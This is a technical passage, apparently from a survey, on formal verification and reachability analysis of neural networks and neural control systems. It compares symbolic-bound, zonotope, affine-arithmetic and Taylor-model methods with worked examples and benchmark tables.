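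Avoiding cuts can sometimes save computing time when a user needs only a proof and not the reachable set. Sidrane and colleagues skipped the set and had the solver search directly for a sequence of states that breaks the rule, through all the steps at once. They used one-step boxes only to build the relaxations. For the largest controller of the cart with the rotating mass, this reduced the time from more than 18 hours to less than 9 minutes. Computing a box requires a separate minimum and maximum for every state variable, while a proof only requires showing that no rule-breaking sequence exists.

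### Choosing where to cut

*OVERT* chose its restart points by hand. Sidrane and Tumova's program chooses them to fit a time budget. Starting from the initial set each time, it analyses one step, then two, then three, until it estimates that a longer analysis would exceed the budget. It then covers the remaining steps in jumps of the length it has reached. The early sets are therefore the tightest, which is useful because an early error passes through all later steps.

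On four of the *OVERT* systems, the program took 20 to 70% less time than the hand-chosen cuts to reach a similar error. The error compares the volumes of the computed boxes with the volumes of boxes around a million simulated states. Giving the program more time usually reduced the error, but not always, because the program makes its choices by rules of thumb.

The safety property being checked can also determine where to cut. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) computes boxes one step at a time until one touches the unsafe region, then recomputes that box from an earlier set through several steps at once. Loose boxes far from the unsafe region stay as they are. If the number of steps per analysis is limited, some wrapping remains, because each recomputation may start from a set that is already too large. *Backward Reachability Analysis of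 Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) uses a similar mix of one-step and multi-step analysis for the reverse problem, finding all states from which a system could enter a given set.

Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, avoid internal cuts by treating the controller and the physical system as one function of the initial state. They report that even when one tool bounds the controller tightly and another bounds the physical system tightly, passing ranges between them gives loose bounds after a few control steps. Their program, DeepNNC, evaluates the combined function at chosen points and uses an estimate of its steepest slope to bound how far it can fall between them. DeepNNC ran 37 to 768 times faster on average than three earlier tools.

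But DeepNNC's guarantee depends on its slope estimate being high enough. It estimates the slope from the points it has evaluated and multiplies the result by a safety factor. If the function is steeper than this estimate somewhere between those points, the computed range can miss reachable states.

### Splitting a network for a compositional proof

In a compositional proof, the set at the cut must contain every output of the first part, and the property must be proved for every point in the set. A larger set makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. If no set in the chosen family meets both, the proof fails even if the property is true.

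*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a system that searches for such a set automatically. It splits a network into pieces, connects them with boxes and uses an existing verifier to analyze each piece. Its rules for placing cuts favor layer boundaries, points where few values cross, later positions, and pieces as large as the verifier can handle. The calculations above support the preference for narrow points, at least for random weights. A late cut also leaves fewer layers to stretch the excess it adds.

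In a small example, the property is y1 > y2, and two hidden values cross the cut. CoVeNN proceeds as follows:

- The verifier's quick bounds give the box [−5, 5] × [−10, 10]. It contains all the hidden values, but the property doesn't follow from it.
- Searching for extreme values among sampled inputs gives [−2, 2] × [−4, 4]. This box misses some values that the first part can produce.
- CoVeNN tries a box between these two, [−3, 3] × [−5, 5]. The verifier can't prove that it contains everything, but the attempt produces proven bounds that are better than the original ones.
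- These bounds give [−4, 4] × [−7, 7], which meets both requirements.

The two smaller boxes fail only the containment requirement, although Duong and colleagues mark them as failing the second requirement too. Both boxes lie inside the final box, where the property holds, so it must also hold on them.

This refinement can tighten each side of the box, but the result is still a box. In the example network, the smallest box for s and d is [0, 2] × [−2, 2], which only shows that y lies in [−2, 4], so refining at that cut cannot prove that y is never negative. The verifier would have to bound s + d there as well, or cut elsewhere.

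Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 robustness properties each, using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Three were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and reconstruct it, and four were residual networks (ResNets) that classify images. The table shows how many properties the verifier NeuralSAT proved alone and inside CoVeNN.

| Network | Layers | Pieces | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN with refinement |
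|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

A second leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 11 properties alone and 59 inside CoVeNN.

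These results are consistent with the lemma. On the larger networks, the uncut verifiers often ran out of memory, so the looser analysis proved more properties by finishing. The advantage disappeared on smaller networks. In a separate test on ResNets with three, six and nine blocks, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT each proved 20 of 30 properties. This tie doesn't show that cutting preserves precision, because the main experiment left the six-block network in one piece, and CoVeNN's rules favour the largest pieces that fit. Measuring how much precision a cut loses would require forcing one on a network that the verifier can also analyse whole.

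Refinement was decisive on the VAEs, but its effect on the ResNets was uneven. With 18 blocks, it tightened only about 6% of the values at the cuts, by about 5%, and still doubled the number of proofs. With 12 and 36 blocks, it added no proofs. Attempting more refinement could also reduce the number of proofs. According to Duong and colleagues, CoVeNN proved 83 properties when it refined 64 values per round and 95 with 128, but only 91 or 92 with 256, because the extra work often exceeded the one-hour time limit.

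Whether a network has a good place to cut is separate from how well a verifier analyses the pieces. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that verifiers generally take a model as fixed and don't check whether it can be divided into modules that preserve its meaning. CoVeNN uses the network's size and connections, and the eight rotations show how much can depend on the weights.

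The car proof by Daggitt and colleagues uses a different kind of condition at the cut. Let p be the current sensor reading, q the previous one and u the controller's output. For readings between −3.25 and 3.25, the network has to satisfy

|u + 2p − q| < 1.25.

This condition allows u to be almost anything between −11 and 11, but the readings determine it to within 1.25. A box would keep only the range from −11 to 11, which also allows a controller that adds nearly 11 to the car's sideways velocity at every step and would send the car off the road. The proof works because the condition relates u to the readings instead of bounding u alone.

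## How does writing bounds in terms of the inputs reduce the error?

The condition in the car proof bounds the controller's output by an expression in the sensor readings. A verifier can do something similar for every neuron automatically. Symbolic bounds are a lower and an upper linear expression in the network's inputs, such as

x1 ≤ s ≤ x1 + 2,

that hold for every permitted input. The verifier substitutes numbers only when it needs them, a step called concretisation. If the inputs fill a box with centre c and radii r, the expression p·x + q ranges over

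p·c + q ± |p|·r.

Interval bound propagation computes numeric bounds at every layer. With symbolic bounds, the verifier writes the result of several layers in terms of the inputs, so coefficients with opposite signs cancel before it computes numeric bounds.

To pass through an affine layer, the verifier combines the expressions of the incoming neurons. Let L and U be the vectors of their lower and upper expressions. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. The new expressions are

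- lower: W⁺L + W⁻U + bias
- upper: W⁺U + W⁻L + bias.

Each bound on a neuron uses the same bound on inputs with positive weights and the opposite bound on inputs with negative weights. For example, the upper expression for d = h1 − h2 is the upper expression for h1 minus the lower one for h2. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) point out in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* that this step uses only linear operations and needs no further relaxation. If L and U are equal, the result is exact. The rotating square therefore causes no wrapping, because u and v are still written in terms of x1 and x2, and the second turn gives exactly −x2.

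### ReluVal and Neurify

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, an early verifier of this kind. The paper's example is a small network that steers an aircraft. Its inputs are the distance D to an intruder, which lies in [4, 6], and the intruder's angle of approach A, which lies in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2D + 3A and D + A, and the output is their difference. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the output stays below 20. Subtracting the expressions symbolically gives D + 2A, which lies in [6, 16], so the output does stay below 20.

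The example works because both hidden neurons are stable. At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the expressions with the constants 0 and u. Both hidden neurons in this report's example network are unstable, so ReluVal gives the same bounds on y as plain boxes, [−2, 6]. To limit this loss, ReluVal repeatedly halves the input ranges. In tests, its symbolic intervals reduced the estimation error by about 86% compared with plain intervals.

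Later that year the same group presented Neurify, in Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. Neurify keeps a linear expression at unstable neurons too. If the neuron's input lies between the expressions L and U, and its numerical range is [l, u], the output lies between

λL and λ(U − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

The full method computes a separate numerical range for each of the two expressions. On average, this relaxation removed about 60% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's constants did.

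In the example network, both hidden inputs range over [−2, 2], so λ = 1/2. Neurify's rule gives:

- h1 between (x1 + x2)/2 and (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
- h2 between (x1 − x2)/2 and (x1 − x2)/2 + 1
- s between x1 and x1 + 2
- d between x2 − 1 and x2 + 1
- y between x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 + x2 + 3.

The range of y is therefore [−3, 5], which is as wide as the range from plain boxes. Both ends are lower by 1. The lower end drops because the lower lines allow h1 and h2 to be negative.

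### Substituting backwards from the output

ReluVal and Neurify work forwards, computing the expressions for each layer from those of the layer before. The verifier DeepPoly and the algorithm CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, start from the output and substitute backwards. For y, the steps are:

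- Write y = s + d.
- Replace s and d by their definitions and collect terms, which gives y = 2·h1 + 0·h2.
- Replace h1 by a line. Its coefficient is positive, so the upper bound uses the upper line and the lower bound the lower line. With both slopes at 1/2, a ≤ y ≤ a + 2.
- Replace a by x1 + x2. Over the input square, y lies in [−2, 4].

Here h2 cancels before the verifier relaxes it. In the forward calculation, the upper bound on s already includes h2's upper line, and the upper bound on d already subtracts h2's lower line. When the verifier adds the two bounds, the lines' terms in x1 and x2 cancel, but the distance between the lines remains.

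CROWN also allows the upper and lower lines to have different slopes, which an earlier method, Fast-Lin, did not. This increased the certified perturbation size by up to 26%. In the example, a lower slope of 0 gives h1 ≥ 0, so y ≥ 0 and the range is exact. The same change helps the forward calculation less, because its lower bound on d still contains h2's upper line.

| Method | Bounds on y |
|---|---|
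| Plain boxes, and ReluVal | [−2, 6] |
| Forward, both slopes 1/2 | [−3, 5] |
| Forward, lower slope 0 | [−2, 5] |
| Backward, both slopes 1/2 | [−2, 4] |
| Backward, lower slope 0 | [0, 4] |
| Exact | [0, 4] |

### How the forward error grows

The difference between the two directions has a simple formula. Take a hidden neuron with lower expression L and upper expression U, followed by two affine layers. Each path from the neuron to an output has a coefficient, the product of its two weights. Let P be the sum of the positive coefficients and N the total size of the negative ones. The neuron contributes P·U − N·L to the forward upper bound. The backward upper bound uses only the net coefficient P − N, with U if it is positive and L if it is negative. The forward bound is therefore looser by

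min(P, N)·(U − L).

For h2, P, N and U − L are all 1, so the forward range is too wide by 1 at each end. Repeating this comparison at each layer shows that backward substitution is never looser than forward propagation if both use the same lines at every neuron.

An affine layer turns a vector of gaps g = U − L into |W|g, which follows from subtracting the lower update from the upper one. Interval bound propagation turns radii r into |W|r in the same way. In the example, the gap is 1 for h1 and h2, 2 for s and d, and 4 for y. So forward symbolic bounds stop the input box from wrapping, but the errors introduced at the ReLUs still wrap. In random orthogonal layers of width n, gaps that start out equal across neurons would grow by a factor of about √(2n/π) per layer.

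In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues describe the final output error as exponential in the error introduced at each neuron. Under the gap rule, however, an early error contributes in proportion to its size, and the exponential factor comes from the number of layers it passes through.

The same rule can explain why forward bounds sometimes get worse when a verifier analyses more steps at once, as they did for the oscillator in the previous section. After a cut, the hidden values become the new inputs, so the gap between their lower and upper expressions restarts at zero. In the example network, the forward lines with slope 1/2 give h1 the range [−1, 2]. If the verifier cuts there, y = 2·h1 lies in [−2, 4], which is tighter than the uncut forward range of [−3, 5].

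The mechanism is therefore enough to produce such a reversal. It also fits the results on the oscillator, where backward bounds did not get looser without cuts. But slopes that depend on the computed ranges may also have contributed, and only a comparison with fixed slopes would separate the two causes.

Backward substitution takes more computation than a single forward pass. A verifier needs numerical ranges at every hidden layer, and to get them for layer k it has to substitute back through the k − 1 layers before it. For ten layers, this makes 45 substitutions. Kern and colleagues call this quadratic growth the main drawback of backward methods. Their own tool works forwards and turns some neurons into new variables.

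### The numbers a relaxation still needs

Symbolic bounds still require some concretisation, because the verifier needs numeric values for l and u before it can draw a ReLU's upper line. If an early layer makes the interval from l to u too wide, later substitution cannot correct the line.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) contains a small network that illustrates this. Its two inputs lie in a disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). After a first layer that is stable on this disc, the network computes

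−ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) = −|x1 − x2|,

whose minimum is −√2. Interval bound propagation gives both ReLU inputs the range [−2, 2]. The two upper lines then add up to 2, so backward substitution can prove only that the output is at least −2. Concretising x1 − x2 over the disc instead gives [−√2, √2]. The upper lines now add up to √2, and the bound is exact.

The paper uses the example to show that its method tightens the bound by a factor of √2. However, it computes the ordinary method's ranges with intervals "for simplicity". On this network, better ranges give the ordinary method the same improvement.

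CROWN computes tighter ranges by running a separate backward pass from each hidden layer. The bound propagator Luna first runs interval bound propagation, then skips these passes where they cannot help, such as at layers with only affine maps before them. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* also describes a faster variant, CROWN-IBP, that uses the interval ranges throughout and runs only the final backward pass.

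Even with a backward pass at every layer, some looseness carries over to later layers. In the example network, the upper bound on s is still 3, as with separate triangles, so the extra neuron ReLU(s − 2) from earlier would still count as unstable.

### Optimising the slopes

Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU. CROWN chooses α by a fixed rule, while its successor α-CROWN searches for the value that gives the tightest final bound. In the example, backward substitution with slope α gives

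y ≥ 2α(x1 + x2) ≥ −4α.

A gradient search lowers α to 0 and reaches the exact bound. On [−2, 2], slopes 0 and 1 give relaxations of equal area, so a rule that minimises the area could also select 1, which gives y ≥ −4.

No single slope suits every bound. For example, proving that h1 − a is never negative requires α = 1. Luna therefore stores a separate set of slopes for each pair of a relaxed layer and the layer where the backward pass started. It also optimises the lower and upper output bounds in separate runs.

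Optimising the slopes can tighten the hidden ranges as well as the output bound. Each step recomputes the hidden ranges with the current slopes, and the gradient of the output bound passes through these calculations. Because the objective includes only the output bound, a step may temporarily loosen a hidden range, which can make more neurons unstable. Luna prevents this by keeping the tightest range found so far.

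Slope optimisation can't improve the upper bound on s in the example. Both h1 and h2 have positive coefficients there, so the bound uses only their upper lines, which are fixed.

The repeated passes take time and memory. A pass from a 4,096-neuron layer to a 2,048-neuron layer needs a matrix of about 8.4 million coefficients for each of the two bounds, unless the layers are sparse. Calculating the gradient also requires intermediate results from every pass.

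The Luna paper reports current running times for 20 optimisation steps on 200 image-classification problems, with networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. On 40 processor cores, Luna finished 170 of the problems within 300 seconds, and the standard Python implementation, auto_LiRPA, finished 100. On the problems that both finished, Luna averaged 45 seconds and auto_LiRPA averaged 137. On a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, both finished all 200 problems, and Luna averaged 13 seconds and auto_LiRPA 25.

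Luna and auto_LiRPA produced nearly the same final bounds in most of the 11 benchmarks. The largest relative difference was on a set of controller networks, where the average bound width was 43.4 for Luna and 48.5 for auto_LiRPA. Both tools optimise slopes, so these figures compare two implementations and don't measure how much the optimisation tightens the bounds.

### Updating hidden ranges during a search

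When the first bounds are too loose for a proof, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Each case restricts the inputs or fixes the state of a neuron, so the hidden ranges could shrink too. But recomputing them for every case is slow, because a network usually has far more hidden neurons than outputs. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing programs therefore computed the hidden ranges once and then improved only the final layer's bounds.

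Their method updates the ranges by reusing expressions that the verifier already has. Suppose the task is to prove that s never exceeds 2.5 in the example network:

- The first backward pass gives s ≤ x1 + 2. This proves the property wherever x1 ≤ 0.5.
- The verifier discards that part, which leaves x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−1, 1].
- Concretising a and b over the smaller box gives [−0.5, 2] for both.
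- The upper lines become h1 ≤ 0.8a + 0.4 and h2 ≤ 0.8b + 0.4.
- Adding them gives s ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4.

The property now holds without any split. Zhou and colleagues call this form of the method relaxed clipping, because it always replaces the remaining inputs with a box. Complete clipping instead applies the linear constraints directly when it bounds selected neurons, which gives tighter ranges but takes more computation per case.

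For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full recalculation of the ranges can take 10 seconds per case, while substituting a smaller input box into the stored expressions takes 0.3 seconds. The next table compares the verifier α,β-CROWN with and without clipping. The times are totals for all the properties it proved.

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Time without clipping | Time with relaxed clipping | Time with complete clipping |
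|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers (lsnc) | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping cut the number of cases by 96% on the first benchmark but the time by only 27%. On the third, it halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the time. The extra precision helped more on harder problems. On a model of a quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to finish in three days, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. On a version with a larger region to verify, only complete clipping finished.

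### Lines that have to hold on a smaller set

The lines can also be tighter if they only have to hold on a smaller set. In the example network, the joint inequality for h1 and h2 lowers the bound on s from 3 to 2 because it only has to hold on the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2, not on the square around it.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, separate the error into geometric loss, which comes from replacing the set of ReLU inputs with a simpler one, and functional loss, which comes from the choice of linear bound on that simpler set. They show that α-CROWN, with optimised slopes, has no functional loss on its box, so the error that remains at the layer is geometric.

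The method adds the constraint that the ReLU inputs are the affine image of an enclosure from the previous layer, then optimises the slopes and constants of the joint bound. It is designed for perturbations measured by Euclidean length. Boxes are especially poor enclosures for these because the corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

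On one adversarially trained classifier of small colour photographs, the results were:

| Method | Images verified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 9% | 8 s |
| Affine-image method | 39.5% | 25 s |
| β-CROWN, with branch and bound | 12.5% | 122 s |
| Affine-image method, with branch and bound | 49% | 49 s |

An attack found misclassified copies of many other images, so no verifier could have exceeded 63.5%. In this test, tighter bounds at each layer achieved more in less time than splitting a looser problem into cases. The experiments applied the new constraint only to the first layer of such networks, so they provide little evidence of how the gain changes with depth.

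### What current verifiers use

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which is built around optimised backward bounds, won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It combines these bounds with branch and bound and with cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) also lists clipping among the verifier's current options.

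The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines optimised slopes with zonotopes, star sets and branch and bound. PyRAT, which came third, relies on zonotopes, and NNV, which came fifth, relies on star sets. Zonotopes and star sets both keep a link to the inputs through shared variables.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of what backward bounds achieve alone. It searches for a counterexample, runs CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. It finished ninth of 13 tools, ahead of some that split problems into cases. Agate, which used interval bound propagation with input splitting, finished last, but a bug that invalidated its counterexamples contributed to its low score.

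### What has to cross a cut

A set of hidden values is not enough for symbolic cancellation after a cut. Suppose the verifier cuts the example network at s and d, with both ReLU slopes at 1/2. The bounds on y depend on what the second part receives:

- **A box.** With s in [−1, 3] and d in [−2, 2], y lies in [−3, 5].
- **Bounds on s and d as expressions in the inputs, with the input set.** These are x1 ≤ s ≤ x1 + 2 and x2 − 1 ≤ d ≤ x2 + 1. They also give [−3, 5], because the bounds on s and d have no input in common that could cancel.
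- **The expressions of each earlier layer, with the input set.** The second part receives s = h1 + h2, d = h1 − h2, the lines for h1 and h2, and the formulas for a and b. It can then cancel h2 and obtain [−2, 4], or [0, 4] with lower slopes of 0.

Expressions in terms of the inputs are enough when all the earlier layers are affine, as in the rotating square. Once ReLUs have introduced errors, the verifier also needs a record of which errors s and d share, which the collapsed expressions no longer contain.

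The input set has to be passed along with the expressions because their only variables are the inputs, and because the lines that bound each ReLU are valid only for the ranges computed from that set. A proof that uses the expressions therefore can't simply be reused for another input set, whereas a proof about a stored box of hidden values can.

Passing this information also means that cutting saves less memory. For an image with 3,072 input values and a cut through 4,096 neurons, the collapsed expressions contain about 25 million coefficients. Passing every layer's expressions avoids storing these coefficients at the cut, but the second analysis then needs the weights and ReLU lines of the whole first part. It can still reuse the hidden ranges from the first analysis instead of recomputing them.

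## How can approximation errors be carried across a cut as variables?

A verifier can record which errors s and d share by giving each approximation error its own variable, as the zonotope rule for the ReLU does with its noise symbols. With e3 for the error at h1 and e4 for the error at h2, the example network has

- s = x1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2
- d = x2 + e3/2 − e4/2.

If both expressions cross the cut, the second part of the analysis can add them:

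y = x1 + x2 + 1 + e3.

The error e4 cancels, and y lies in [−2, 4], compared with [−3, 5] if only the box for s and d crosses the cut.

Backward substitution with both slopes at 1/2 also gave [−2, 4]. It agrees with the zonotope method whenever both use the same parallel lines at every ReLU. In both methods, the final coefficient of an error is the sum of its signed contributions along all paths to the output. The zonotope method takes only one forward pass, and the second part of the network can be analyzed without the weights of the first. But it requires the upper and lower lines at each ReLU to have the same slope.

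### Passing on the set, or the set with its symbols

A verifier can pass a zonotope across a cut as a plain set of points (s, d), described by a centre and a list of generators. This description doesn't record where the noise symbols came from, but the verifier still computes [−2, 4] for y in the second part, because the set preserves the relation between s and d. Alternatively, the verifier can label each generator with its symbol, so that the one belonging to x1 can still be identified in the second part.

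The labels matter when the second part uses an input again. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a value past one or more layers. Suppose one carries x1 past the cut, and the second part computes s − x1. With labels, x1 cancels and leaves 1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which lies in [0, 2]. Without labels, the analysis has to treat s and x1 as independent and gets [−2, 4]. The true range is [0, 1], because s − x1 equals the larger of |x1| and |x2|.

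The labels also matter when a property relates the output to the input. For example, only the calculation with labels proves that s is never less than x1.

Another way to keep the relation is to treat x1 as a value at the cut and pass on a zonotope of triples (s, d, x1). The zonotope then needs one extra coordinate for every value that a skip connection carries across the cut.

In a control loop, the current state always affects the next state in two ways, through the controller and directly through the physics. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) gives an example in which the next state is sin(x) − u + 0.1w. Here x starts in [0, 1], u is the output of a small network, and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The expressions for sin(x) and u both contain the symbol for the initial state, with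 coefficients 0.42 and 0.2, so subtracting u from sin(x) leaves a coefficient of 0.22. The next state then lies in [−0.1, 0.8]. Combining the separate ranges of sin(x), u and w gives [−0.5, 1.2], almost twice as wide.

The same happens when a controller holds its output over two steps. Suppose each step replaces the state x with −x + u, where u is the same in both steps and x and u both start in [−1, 1]. After two steps, u cancels and the state returns to its initial value, but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] after the first step and [−3, 3] after the second.

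According to Trapiello and colleagues, several tools lose these dependencies when they switch between one program for the network and another for the physics. One earlier tool passed zonotopes between the two programs, which preserved relations among the values in each zonotope but not the relation between the controller's input and its output.

The labels have to be unique. If the second part started numbering errors from 1 again, a new error could get the label of an unrelated old one. The program might then cancel the two errors, and the result might no longer contain every reachable value. Trapiello and colleagues therefore create a new label for every new symbol. To add two expressions, their program adds the coefficients with the same label and keeps the others separate.

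### A symbol for every unstable neuron

Affine arithmetic is the general method of calculating with such expressions. Krukowski and colleagues replace the standard zonotope slope λ = u/(u − l) with one equal to λ², because it gave small overestimates in their trials. In the example network, this lowers the slope from 1/2 to 1/4 and increases the coefficient of the new error symbol from 1/2 to 3/4. The next table also includes slope 0, which makes the ReLU's output independent of its input.

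| Slope at both ReLUs | y, with symbols kept | y, with s and d boxed | s − x1, with symbols kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | [−2, 4] | [−3, 5] | [0, 2] |
| 1/4 | [−1, 4] | [−2.5, 5.5] | [−0.5, 3.5] |
| 0 | [0, 4] | [−2, 6] | [−1, 5] |
| Exact | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | [0, 1] |

A smaller slope tightens y because it raises the lower bound on h1, and the larger error at h2 cancels. But it loosens s − x1 because s contains less of x1 to cancel. With slope 0, the expressions for s and d don't contain the inputs, yet y is exact as long as e3 and e4 are carried across the cut.

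Krukowski and colleagues compared affine arithmetic with interval bound propagation on image classifiers, including networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their test inputs were blends of two images, close to the point where the predicted label changes. For each input, they compared the widest interval among the predicted probabilities with the range of 1,000 sampled outputs.

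On the medium and large MNIST networks, the intervals from affine arithmetic were close to the sampled ones. Since the true range lies between the two, both must be close to it. Interval bound propagation gave much looser intervals, especially on networks trained in the usual way. Its intervals were closer to those from affine arithmetic on networks trained against interval bounds, and closest when that training used large perturbations.

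This comparison shows the combined benefit of removing the box after every layer, but not how much a single cut loosens the bounds, because Krukowski and colleagues did not test affine arithmetic with boxes at only some of the layers.

### Errors in a rotated box

Affine arithmetic adds symbols at every layer. Doubletons avoid this by storing all the errors in one box whose axes can turn. A doubleton is a set of the form

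{ x + Cr + Qq },

where r and q each range over a box. The term Cr contains the dependence on the inputs, and Qq contains the accumulated errors. The columns of Q are the axes of the error box.

An affine map with matrix L changes C to LC and Q to LQ, without any loss. An activation function then adds new errors, which lie in a box with ordinary axes. The program has to combine them with the old errors in a single box:

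- Compute the QR decomposition LQ = Q′R, where Q′ is orthogonal and R is triangular. The columns of Q′ are the new axes.
- In these axes, the old errors are Rq. The new errors δ are Q′ᵀδ, where Q′ᵀ is the transpose of Q′.
- Take the box hull of their sum.

As in Moore's program, the matrices have to be multiplied before the intervals go in.

This method comes from Lohner's work on differential equations. To see its effect, we can use the 45-degree rotation again, but start from a single point and add an error of up to δ in each coordinate after every turn. If the verifier takes a new box each time, the box's radius grows from ρ to √2·ρ + δ per turn and reaches 36.2δ after eight turns.

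With a doubleton, the axes turn with the old errors, so these don't wrap again. The program boxes each new error only once. Boxing enlarges the error by a factor of √2 after an odd number of turns, when the axes are diagonal, and doesn't enlarge it after an even number. After eight turns, the total radius is 4√2·δ + 4δ, or about 9.7δ. Separate symbols give the same radius, but they need 16 generators, while the doubleton needs two.

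The first new axis points along the first column of LQ, so the axes depend on the column order. Krukowski and colleagues therefore also describe a version that reorders the columns by the widths of their errors before the decomposition. Another option is to use LQ itself as the new axes. The old errors then don't wrap at all, but if two columns are nearly parallel, even a small new error can have large coefficients along these axes. Network layers also change width, whereas the differential equations keep the same number of variables. When the next layer is narrower, Krukowski and colleagues decompose only a square block of LQ.

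Doubletons and affine arithmetic gave nearly identical bounds where Krukowski and colleagues could run both. But doubletons require multiplying full matrices, which takes time proportional to the cube of the widest layer's width. This is fast for a differential equation with a few variables. Doubletons were too slow for even the smallest convolutional architecture on colour images, and Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic for networks.

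### Error intervals with stored matrices

A Taylor model represents a value as a polynomial in the initial variables plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic preserves the dependence on the inputs by keeping the polynomial symbolic. But it passes the remainder through each layer as a box, so the errors are still subject to the wrapping effect.

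Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, prevent much of this with symbolic remainders. Let M_i be the linear part of layer i, which combines its weights with the linear coefficients of the polynomials that approximate its activation functions. The program POLAR works as follows:

- After layer 1, it stores the box J1 of new errors.
- At layer 2, it stores the matrix M2 with J1, and adds a new box J2.
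- At layer 3, it updates the matrix for J1 to M3·M2, stores M3 with J2, and adds J3.
- When it needs numbers, it evaluates J3 + M3·J2 + M3·M2·J1 by applying each matrix to its box.

In the example network, polynomials of degree 1 leave errors at h1 and h2 that each lie in [−1/2, 1/2]. If the program replaces the errors with intervals at s and d, it gets [−1, 1] at each, and these add up to [−2, 2] at y. If it multiplies the matrices up to y first, the two errors have coefficients 2 and 0, and they contribute only [−1, 1]. Adding x1 + x2 + 1 gives [−3, 5] in the first case and [−2, 4] in the second. Both calculations keep the inputs as variables, so the whole difference comes from how the errors are handled.

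Huang and colleagues tested the technique on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons and acts every 0.1 seconds. The next table gives the remainder's width for the altitude after 50 control steps. It also covers a second technique, which can approximate an activation function with a Bernstein polynomial instead of a Taylor polynomial. A Bernstein polynomial is built from the function's values at evenly spaced points. A dash means the program could not complete the 50 steps.

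| Initial radius | Degree | Plain Taylor models | Symbolic remainders | Bernstein polynomials | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.00052 | 0.000065 | 0.00050 | 0.000065 |
| 0.1 | 2 | – | 0.0023 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.0018 | 0.00022 | 0.0017 | 0.00022 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0019 | 0.0078 | 0.0016 |
| 0.4 | 4 | – | – | – | 0.037 |

At radius 0.05 and degree 3, symbolic remainders made the remainder eight times narrower. They also reduced the running time from 273 to 251 seconds, so the tighter sets saved more time than the extra matrix products took. At radius 0.2, the time fell from 721 to 412 seconds.

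The eightfold improvement applies only to the remainder, and most of the reachable set may come from the polynomial. The goal was to bring the altitude into an interval 0.12 wide, and at radius 0.05 even the plain remainder takes up less than half a percent of that width. The technique matters more when a run would fail without it. At radius 0.1 and degree 2, plain Taylor models failed, but either technique alone was enough for the run to finish.

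At degree 3, the improvement falls from a factor of eight at radius 0.1 to about five at radius 0.2, probably because symbolic remainders cancel errors only through the linear part of each layer. POLAR still evaluates the nonlinear terms with intervals, and these terms grow faster as the set gets larger.

POLAR also replaces the stored errors with a single box at the end of each pass through the controller. Errors from different neurons can therefore cancel inside the controller, but not in the physics that follows. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' objection that errors in Taylor model methods still accumulate over time.

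Symbolic remainders also take more computation per layer as the network gets deeper. Each layer requires updating the matrices of all earlier layers, so the total time grows quadratically with the number of layers, rather than linearly as with plain Taylor models.

### New variables at selected neurons

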